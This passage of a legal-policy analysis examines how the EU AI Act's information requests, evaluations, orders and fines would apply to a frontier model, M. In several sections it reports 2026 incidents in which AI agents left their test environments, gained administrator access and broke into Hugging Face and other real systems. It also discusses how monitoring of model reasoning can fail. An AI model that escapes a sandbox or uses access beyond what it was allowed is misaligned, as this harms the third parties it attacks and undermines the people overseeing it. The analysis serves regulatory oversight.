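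This argument is weaker than it seems, because Article 55 covers only general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(63) excludes research prototypes from that category. A recital cannot override that definition. The reference to "development" still matters, because a company that releases a model must deal with risks that arose while it was building the model, such as the theft of its weights during training, and with risks from any further training. The duty to notify the Commission of a model's computing power can also apply before release. But these rules make most sense for models that are headed for the market. A model that its developer will never sell is probably outside Article 55, even if it is the developer's most dangerous model.

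Much then depends on whether the internal model counts as separate from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission dates a model's life from its large pre-training run, so if OpenAI built both from the same run, the Commission could treat them as one model that is already on the market. The two are comparable in scale, but that alone does not show that they came from the same run.

GPT-6 Astra raises the same issue. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra but is distinct because it had different post-training (the later rounds of training that shape much of a model's behaviour). If the two share a pre-training run, the guidelines suggest that the incident belongs in the risk assessment for Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. The difference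 in post-training is a fair reason to leave the incident out when assessing Astra's propensities, since post-training could have removed the tendency to attack other systems. It is a weaker reason when assessing capabilities, because a model acquires many of them in pre-training.

Anthropic can rely on the exemption more easily, because its incidents occurred in testing before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But Anthropic learned of them only in July, when Opus 4.7 was already on sale. The discovery was therefore new evidence about a released model, which Anthropic had to take into account under Article 55(1)(b) even if the exemption covered the testing.

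The Code's update test also counts incidents that involve a similar model, which can be an unreleased one. A model of comparable scale from the same developer is an obvious candidate. The break-in could therefore oblige OpenAI to reconsider GPT-5.6 Sol even if that model had taken no part in it. The internal model, however, would have no Model Report of its own, because OpenAI never placed it on the market.

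### Warnings without a victim

Eight days after the break-in ended, the public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion, and its records helped OpenAI connect the attack to its own agents.

Earlier warnings had much less effect. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage of an internal service. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or how significant it was. The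 company concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

M's result of 10 July is more like these warnings than the break-in. It is evidence of what a model can do, and no injured company is asking for an explanation. If M's provider decides the result is not urgent, outsiders are unlikely to object unless the researchers publish it.

An incident can go unnoticed even when it has a victim. Anthropic's earliest incidents went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. If Hugging Face had been less alert, Anthropic might still not know that Opus 4.7 had reached a real company's database.

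The break-in weakens the best excuse M's provider has, which is that results from a simulated network are weak evidence about a real one. OpenAI concluded from the incident that the skills its models had shown in simulated attacks carry over to real systems. If M is similar to the models involved, the break-in may be a reason for M's provider to update its Model Report, even though M was not involved. M's provider would have to recognise that the incident is relevant to M, because OpenAI sends the incident report about Hugging Face to the AI Office and need not mention M in it.

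## The Commission's information requests of August to November 2026

Article 91 gives the Commission the power to request information, so the AI Office can ask M's provider whether M could do what OpenAI's agents did in the break-in. It does not have to wait for the provider to see that the break-in is relevant to M. The Commission first used this power in August 2026, three weeks after it took effect, and in November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

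### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's official text of *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The second category is wide, and for M it would presumably cover the records of the February test, any results since 10 July, and the messages in which managers decided what to do about them.

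Article 91 lets the Commission request information that is necessary for checking compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. It can therefore send general questions to many companies at once, as it did in August. But somebody at the AI Office still has to think of the right question, which is much easier with a hint that something is wrong.

The power applies only to providers, so the AI Office cannot use it to make the outside researchers hand over their tool set, though they may well do so voluntarily. It also covers only information, which probably does not include the results of tests that nobody has run. If the AI Office asks how often M succeeds against a defended network, and the provider has never tested this, the provider can truthfully answer that it does not know. That answer would be awkward in September, because the provider would have known of the July result for two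 months. The Commission could also respond by evaluating M itself under Article 92.

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not say how long the deadline should be. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which contains the procedural rules, requires the Commission to consider all the interests concerned when it sets the deadline. The Commission may extend it if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons, but must first consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. A provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes in it.

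The AI Office may also start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. This could suit a result like M's, because an engineer can often explain in an hour what a test measured, while doing so by letter might take weeks. The dialogue is optional, and the AI Office would be wise to skip it if a provider seems to be stalling. The Commission's power to fine a provider is also less clear for a misleading remark in conversation than for a misleading answer to a formal request.

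The scientific panel, which has 60 members, can request information only by asking the Commission to send the request and giving its reasons. The Commission may do so if the panel needs the information for its tasks and the request is proportionate. Panel members who read about M and wanted to see the February test records could get them this way if the Commission agreed.

### Whether a "simple" request requires an answer

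The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He writes that the letters were less simple than their title suggests. The title also raises a legal question, because elsewhere in the Act a company may ignore a "simple" request.

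According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the AI Office can send either a simple request or a request by formal decision for certain AI systems it supervises under Article 75(1). A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A recipient of the August letters might have hoped the same rule applied to models.

The title of a request does not affect the provider's duty to answer it. Article 91 has only one kind of request, and its fifth paragraph says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The duty applies even though Article 91(4) requires the letter to warn only of fines for bad answers, not of fines for silence, because the fifth paragraph creates the duty regardless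 of what the letter warns about. Mondaq also treats requests under Article 91 as binding. So if the August letters named Article 91 as their legal basis, as a request to a model provider about its compliance should, the recipients had to answer them.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a breach of Article 55 itself, so M's provider could not lower its maximum fine by hiding the July result. The Commission would also find it easier to prove a false answer than an inadequate risk assessment.

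Each request for information also restarts the period in which the Commission can impose a fine, which is normally five years from the breach. In most cases, the total cannot exceed ten years.

### The first round

The letters went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be too late. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The later date may come from the announcement, since 29 August was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted on LinkedIn that weekend about her readiness to enforce the Act, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

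On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming them. Probably not all of them had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq reports that the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests about copyright and summaries of training data, and sent a separate set about safety and security to developers that included some of the most advanced in the world. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

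The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model.
- **External evaluation.** It asked what access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring after release.** It asked how companies monitor the use of a model once it is on the market.

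This description comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, on the website of Nemko Digital, a company that sells AI compliance services, but it agrees with Virkkunen's own statements. The question about evaluators' recommendations is the most useful one for a finding like M's, because it concerns what a company did after outsiders told it something unwelcome. The question about monitoring is less useful than it sounds, because the Commission apparently asked how companies monitor their models, not what they have found. M's provider could describe its procedures accurately and at length without mentioning the worrying result they had turned up in July.

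In October, several outlets reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These were probably the August requests rather than new ones. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that the Commission had previously confirmed the requests without naming any company, so the companies' names were new information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The August letters covered the same subjects.

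Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* went further and reported that the Commission had opened an investigation and that the requests followed the advice of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October. The October meeting cannot have prompted letters sent in August, and a month later Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible next step. A request for information can be the first step towards an investigation, but the Commission can also read the answer and take no further action.

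DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists, during a visit to Lisbon on 9 and 10 November, that all the companies had replied. Eleven weeks after sending the letters, the AI Office was still analysing the answers. The delay is not surprising given the Office's size. It had a little over 140 staff earlier in the year, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, but its staff also have to read Model Reports and incident reports.

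### The second round

On 6 November, the Commission sent more specific questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson added that the questions covered changes to the companies' risk assessments and to their security and safety practices.

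Virkkunen said the Commission was asking new questions because it lacked an overall picture, although the companies had sent incident reports. She believed that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports.

This need not contradict the officials who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the public knew. They meant the incidents that had come to light by then, and one said the companies would report more, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Many more incidents came to light afterwards, and Virkkunen made clear that her complaint also covered other companies.

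She also said that companies must always report an incident. The Act requires this only for serious incidents, so a company could lawfully have left unreported some of the cases that the Commission read about in the newspapers. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask about any incident that is relevant to compliance, whether or not it caused one of the harms on the Act's list. The question about how companies have changed their risk assessments is especially well chosen, because if OpenAI answers that it has changed nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, it will have to be ready to explain why a model that took part in the break-in needed no new assessment.

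OpenAI might object that some of the questions concern models it never released. Punto Informatico reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but will apply them if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This position goes further than the Act's wording on research prototypes.

But the objection would not help OpenAI much here, because the AI Office can ask about an unreleased model to check the risk assessments for similar models on the market. A company that refuses to answer on this ground also takes a considerable risk, since the Commission could fine it and the Court of Justice might uphold the fine.

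By early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. In late November, Uuk reported on an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those statements.

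On 2 December, the Commission sent new requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### A question about models that are harder to monitor

According to Uuk, one of the Commission's November questions was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, rather than about an incident. Of the publicly known uses of Article 91, this is the closest to a case like M's, in which there is worrying evidence but no victim.

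Companies monitor their agents partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, usually with the help of another model. If an agent plans to leave its sandbox, the plan may appear there first. This method stops working well if a model writes down less of its reasoning, writes it in a form people cannot follow, or writes reasoning that has little to do with what it then does. Such a change harms nobody by itself and is neither a serious incident nor a near miss, but it may let the next agent that leaves its sandbox get further before anyone notices.

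Uuk does not say which models the Commission had in mind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September, is an obvious possibility. It did well on ARC Prize's puzzle games even with its reasoning effort set to "none", and a model that can complete long tasks while writing out little reasoning gives a monitor less to read. This is only a hint that Astra would be harder to monitor, because its performance on puzzle games may not carry over to cyberattacks, and OpenAI can also monitor the commands that an agent runs.

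A useful answer to the Commission would therefore contain figures. Suppose a company plants 100 examples of misbehaviour in an agent's records, and its monitor catches 95 of them with the old model but only 80 with the new one. The number of missed cases has risen from five to twenty, but without figures the company could describe this as a modest decline in detection. If the company's Model Report relied on monitoring to keep the risk acceptable, and the company discovered the decline after release, it would probably have to update the report. If it already knew about the decline before release, it should have included it in the first report.

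The parallel with M is not exact, because a model that is harder to monitor has a weaker safeguard but has not necessarily become better at anything dangerous. The legal position is still much the same, because the Act has no express rule obliging a provider to report either finding on its own, and the Commission can ask about both. It could ask about monitoring because reports on the subject already existed.

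### How the AI Office hears of a problem

Under the Act, the AI Office can learn of a problem in several ways. Article 89(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, says it may take the necessary actions to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow approved codes of practice. The European Commission's *Recital 162* adds that the Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative, after its own monitoring, or at the request of national market surveillance authorities. Monitoring can be as simple as reading new research. If the researchers publish their result on M, a member of the safety unit who follows the field should see it within days.

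The Office has also opened three channels through which people can report a problem. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how they differ:

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Can it carry M's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No, it excludes the duties of model providers |
| Complaints from downstream providers | Companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model | No | Yes, if a customer learns of the result |
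| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes, if an insider comes forward |

The outside researchers can still raise concerns only informally, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55.

A customer's complaint carries more weight but takes more work. According to ai-act-law.eu, it must describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the customer believes the provider infringed them. For M, the customer would have to argue that the provider failed to reassess the risk after July, which is difficult without knowing what the provider did internally. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the customer's views before closing the proceedings, which gives the AI Office a reason to take a well-argued complaint seriously.

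The whistleblower tool matters most when only the provider's own staff know about a finding. An employee can use it anonymously in any EU language, follow the report's progress and answer further questions. Suppose M's provider had found the six successes itself and its managers had decided to delay disclosing them until after the next product launch. An engineer who disagreed could tell the AI Office which test to ask about, and the Office would then send the provider a request that it could not answer truthfully without disclosing the result. But this depends on the engineer knowing that the tool exists and being willing to risk their career over a result that has not harmed anyone.

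The remaining source is the press, which has already informed Brussels of several incidents. It is a poor source for capability findings because they have no victims who might contact a newspaper. Journalists would probably report M's result if the researchers published it, but the AI Office should have noticed it by then.

### A letter to M's provider

Suppose the researchers publish their result on 21 August and the AI Office writes to M's provider a week later. The letter should ask mostly for facts, because the provider can defend almost any answer to a question such as "Do you consider M's risks acceptable?" Better questions would include:

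1. When did you first learn that M can complete the simulated attack in more than one run in ten, and from whom?
2. What were the results of every test of M's hacking skills since 1 March, with the tools and the number of runs for each?
3. Which safeguards have you added or changed since 10 July, and on which dates?
4. Who decided whether to update the Model Report, and what reasons did they record?

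The fourth question would work only if the provider has signed the Code. A non-signatory could provide its current technical documentation and explain how its response fits the means of compliance it described to the Commission. The other three questions work for any provider and would fill much of the gap that Article 55 leaves. The slow provider in the earlier example, which started new tests in October, would have to admit in September that it had neither tested M again nor restricted it. Few companies would want to send that answer, so the letter might lead the provider to speed up its tests before replying.

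If nobody outside the provider knows about the result, the AI Office has no reason to send this letter. It could still find out by regularly asking every provider of a model with systemic risk the same question, for example every three months: "Since your last answer, has any test shown that a released model is materially more capable in one of the listed areas of risk than you had reported?" M's provider would then have to disclose the six successes or risk a fine for a false answer.

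A provider might object that this turns a power to ask questions into a reporting duty that the legislature chose not to create. The objection has some force, since Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents, and a court might not accept endless general questions as "necessary" for assessing compliance. But the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks continues after release, and the Commission can hardly check whether a provider is meeting it without knowing what the provider has learned about its model. One short question every three months would also burden providers much less than the August questionnaire. The AI Office should at least try it, because otherwise it has to rely on the next Model Report or a whistleblower to learn of a finding that only the provider knows about.

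## From scientific alert to evaluation to order: Articles 90, 92 and 93

Suppose M's provider truthfully tells the AI Office, in reply to its letter, that it has known about the six successes since 10 July, has run no new tests, and considers the result too weak to justify restricting M. That answer leaves M on sale without new safeguards. To change that, the Office can test M under Article 92 and the Commission can order measures under Article 93. An alert from the scientific panel under Article 90 can start this process, which can end in a fine under Article 101.

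By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an alert, an evaluation, an order or a fine. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reported only requests for information. The Act and two sets of procedural rules are therefore the best guide to how these powers would work on M.

### An alert from the scientific panel

The Commission had appointed the panel's members by 2 June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists all 60, most of whom work in academia. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, are also members. No member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

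According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for being classified as a model with systemic risk. The second ground is useful for a model below the computing threshold but adds nothing for M, which is already above it.

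Suspicion is enough to meet the test, which does not mention harm. The European Commission's *Recital 163* explains that alerts are meant to trigger follow-ups such as investigations. The panel could hardly serve that purpose if it had to wait for someone to be harmed.

The word "concrete" naturally rules out general worries, such as a warning that language models are becoming good at hacking. M's provider might argue that a risk is not concrete until somebody uses M in a real attack, but that reading is less natural. An alert about M could name the model, the attack, the success rate and the tools. Its weak point would be its reliance on a simulated network, so the panel should add what it knows about how many European networks are as poorly defended and whether anyone can download the tool set. The alert must also set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider.

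Although the standard of suspicion is low, an alert needs many votes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of all members must approve it, which means 31 on a panel of 60. The panel covers many subjects, so its few specialists in cyberattacks would have to persuade many colleagues who have never run a test in that field. The panel's rules of procedure may allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object in time count as agreeing, and this would make a majority easier to reach. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

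The same regulation gives M's researchers, who have no formal right to complain, a possible way to be heard. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may have a public hearing organised to gather evidence for an alert, and the researchers could explain their tool set there. If the panel also wants the provider's own test records, a third of its members (20) must support asking the Commission for them.

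Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the matter. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the answer arrives. It must also inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it acts.

The panel may already have sent an alert without the public knowing. The rules require its opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for confidential information, but do not expressly mention alerts. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, models that are hard to monitor, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones). The European Commission does not say that the meeting led to an alert.

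### When and how the AI Office may test a model

*Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. If the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, the AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

M meets both. A provider that has run no new tests cannot supply the information the AI Office needs to judge its risk assessment, even if it answers honestly. Because of the words "in particular", the Office can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for an alert, so it could begin on the day it reads the researchers' paper.

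The AI Office must consult the Board first, but the article requires neither the Board's consent nor a meeting. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. A model's success rate can change a great deal in that time, so the AI Office should consult the Board in writing rather than wait for the next meeting.

To evaluate a model, the European Commission can demand far more access than an ordinary customer has. Its procedural rules of July 2026 allow it to request access through an application programming interface (API, a connection through which software can use the model), or to the source code, the weights, or the servers on which the model runs. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. For M, these would include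 filters that block requests to attack a network, at least while the testers measure what M can do without them. The testers should then repeat some runs with the filters on to find out what an ordinary customer could do.

The Commission may also specify how fast the access must be, which limits how many test runs evaluators can complete and therefore how precisely they can estimate a model's success rate. Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval). Sixty successes in a hundred runs would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. If each run takes eight hours, a hundred runs take more than a month one at a time, but less than two days twenty at a time. A provider that allowed only one run at a time could therefore delay the result without refusing any request.

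The European Commission can require the provider to stop logging the tests, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. Otherwise M's provider could see which attacks the testers tried and block only those, making the model look safer than it was.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, select from a list it draws up after a public call, or use an EU procurement procedure. When judging the experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they had with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against the people who know M best. If the outside researchers signed a contract with the provider to get access to M, the provider might object to their appointment. The Commission could still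 appoint someone else to run their tool set.

The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to learn about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. For M, this would justify taking a day or two, because it could reveal, for instance, an obvious fault in the February test network before the testers built their own.

### What the AI Office has to test with

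The AI Office would have few people to run these tests. In July 2026 its safety team had 38 members and its regulation and compliance team had 34, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In August it named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Abate was also on the scientific panel's list of members in November.

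The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment, a German trade news site citing Heise. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but did not say which models it would test. After the events of July, the AI Office has good reason to build these environments carefully, because an agent that escaped from one could harm others, for example by attacking a hospital.

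The Commission had difficulty getting access to Claude Mythos Preview before the powers took effect. In April, it did not answer when The Decoder asked whether the AI Office could use the model. In May, the Commission was still seeking access without success, while OpenAI was sharing a model for cybersecurity work with the AI Office, The Parliament Magazine reported. A Commission spokesman promised to secure access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

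Anthropic then offered access to ENISA rather than to the AI Office. ENISA still had no access by 1 July because the US government had since banned the model's export, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received access in September, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). There is no public evidence that the AI Office itself ever tested Mythos Preview.

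Anthropic caused only part of the delay. In June the EU side still had to arrange a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. A formal request under Article 92 would not have solved that problem or lifted an American export ban. A fine for refusing access looks unfair if the provider's home government forbids it to hand over the model, though the Commission could still consider whether that model should be on sale in the EU.

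On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes embedded evaluators as qualified outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The workshop will cover what qualifications evaluators need, whether they should see unreleased models and incident records, and when a company may redact or delay their reports.

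Embedded evaluators could find what requests for information tend to miss. If M's own developers had built the July tool set and not disclosed their six successes, an evaluator working beside them might have seen the results that week. But an evaluator whose contract allows reports only to the company's managers adds little, so the workshop should settle when an evaluator may write directly to the AI Office.

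Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct evaluations for two stated purposes, and general monitoring is not one of them. The Office therefore cannot assume that it may place evaluators in every company permanently, and it will probably need the company's agreement for longer arrangements.

### Two gaps in the power to order measures

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do three kinds of things:

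- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so these are orders in practice.

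Point (a) does not mention Article 55. Articles 53 and 54 deal mainly with documentation and EU representatives, so the Commission could use point (a) to make M's provider update its technical documentation, but not to make it reassess M's risks, the duty that matters most after the July result.

This may be a drafting mistake, since the Commission can request information about compliance with Article 55 and fine a provider for breaching it. But the legislature left the wording unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The wording also makes sense if the legislature wanted the Commission to have evidence before ordering safety measures, which can be costly. A court would probably apply point (a) as written.

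Point (b) then becomes the main route, and it requires an evaluation by the AI Office or its experts. Even if the UK's AISI tested M a thousand times and published every run, the Commission could not order mitigation on that basis alone. It might shorten its own evaluation by reviewing AISI's records and repeating only a few runs. Under Article 92, the Commission "may" request access to a model, so it could arguably base an evaluation entirely on existing records, but a provider would have a fair chance of persuading a court that nobody had evaluated its model.

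Even a low success rate can be a serious concern if many people could obtain the tools and a successful attack could do great damage. Suppose the AI Office's experts find that M succeeds in 60 of 100 runs on the original simulated network, but in only 4 of 100 on one with active defenders. The provider would call the second result reassuring, but a criminal does not need to break into any particular company. If each of 50 similarly defended companies faces one attack with a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.96^50).

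The harshest measures, in point (c), do not require an evaluation. There is a good reason for this. If a provider refused to let anybody test its model, an evaluation might never take place, and the Commission would need some other way to protect the public. A provider could still argue that point (c) must require an evaluation, because it makes little sense to demand more evidence for adding a filter than for removing a model from the market. In any case, a measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and comply with the general EU principle of proportionality. For M, the Commission would need to explain why it had not first tried a milder measure, such as limiting M's use for network attacks to customers whose identity the provider has checked.

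Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can act faster in an emergency by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and there must be a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The slow provider's inaction after 10 July might qualify as an apparent breach of Article 55(1)(b).

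A provider could challenge this power in court. It appears in an implementing regulation meant to set out the details of evaluations and fines, and neither Article 92 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how it may do so in urgent cases. That reply is reasonable for measures that restrict a model, but less so for other measures.

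### Hearings and binding commitments

Article 94 (headed "Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model" in *Section 5*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives model providers the rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly.

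If everything went smoothly, M's case might proceed as follows. The calendar again ignores public holidays and takes 10 July to be a Monday.

| Date | Step | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | The researchers publish, and panel members start drafting an alert | The example |
| 11 September | The panel adopts the alert | Assumption |
| 25 September | The AI Office decides to evaluate M | Two-week limit |
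| 2 October | After consulting the Board, the Commission requests access | Assumption |
| 9 October to 3 November | Experts test M | Assumption: 20 business days, as the Code suggests for providers |
| 6 November | The Commission tells the provider which safeguards it intends to order | Assumption |
| 20 November | The provider's time to respond ends | Ten working days |
| 21 November | The Commission orders the safeguards | Article 93(1)(b) |

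The order would come 134 days after the researchers showed what M could do. Several of the assumptions are generous, since the Commission was still reading the answers to its August letters in November. The AI Office could save five weeks by starting to investigate on 21 August without waiting for an alert.

A voluntary agreement may be quicker than an order. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the provider offers to implement mitigation measures, the European Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Article 93(3) does not require an evaluation first, whereas the Commission could order such measures only after evaluating the model.

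An agreement can also fill other gaps in the Act. M's provider could promise to let only vetted customers use M for network attacks, to repeat its tests within four weeks of a better tool set appearing, and to report any success rate above 70% to the AI Office within ten days. The last promise would set a deadline for reporting capability findings, which neither the Act nor the Code does. A provider might well accept that deadline in exchange for the Commission's declaration, because the provider would then know what it had to do.

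The weakness of a binding commitment is that the provider may not face a fine for breaking it. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and it is debatable whether a measure the provider offered counts as requested. The decision that makes a commitment binding should therefore state that the Commission requests the measures in it. In any case, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider ignores its commitments, the measures do not work, or the systemic risk has changed significantly. If M's success rate rose from 60% to 90% the following spring, the provider could not rely on the old agreement to avoid further action by the AI Office.

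### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and it is €15 million for smaller ones. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently breached the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or did not carry out a measure requested under Article 93. M's slow provider was at least arguably negligent, since it knew of the result and left M unchanged for months. Article 55 is among the relevant provisions, so the Commission could fine this provider without evaluating M or ordering anything. This partly makes up for the absence of Article 55 from the list in Article 93, because a company that expects a large fine for not reassessing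 its model will often reassess it without an order.

Once the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. It may see every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under strict conditions. These rules protect the provider and should also reassure researchers who gave the AI Office confidential details of an attack method, although the Commission can agree to less redaction if the provider's defence requires it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

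It is unclear whether the Commission can also impose a daily penalty until the provider obeys. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the passage on setting the amount, but the sentence that creates the power mentions only fines. Without a daily penalty, a rich provider could pay one fine and keep its model on sale, and the Commission would then have to bring a second case for the continuing breach.

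### What an order can do once people have downloaded the weights

If M runs only on the provider's servers, the provider can withdraw it within hours of being ordered to. But the order covers only the EU market, so a criminal outside the EU could still use M to attack a hospital in Lyon. A filter on the provider's servers would protect that hospital better if it applied to customers everywhere, so an order to mitigate the risk may be more useful than an order to withdraw M, as well as milder.

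Withdrawal and recall are harder to apply to models with published weights. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, but the AI Office would presumably apply the same ideas to models. Withdrawal means preventing a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of an open model can delete its own download page, but it cannot retrieve or disable copies on other people's computers.

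Article 93 also applies only to providers. A website that hosts a copy of M without offering it under its own name is probably not M's provider, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to order the site to remove the copy. M's provider could ask the site to remove it, and many sites would agree. The provider could also warn companies that have built products on M. National authorities supervise most such products, according to Mondaq, and could raise the matter with those companies.

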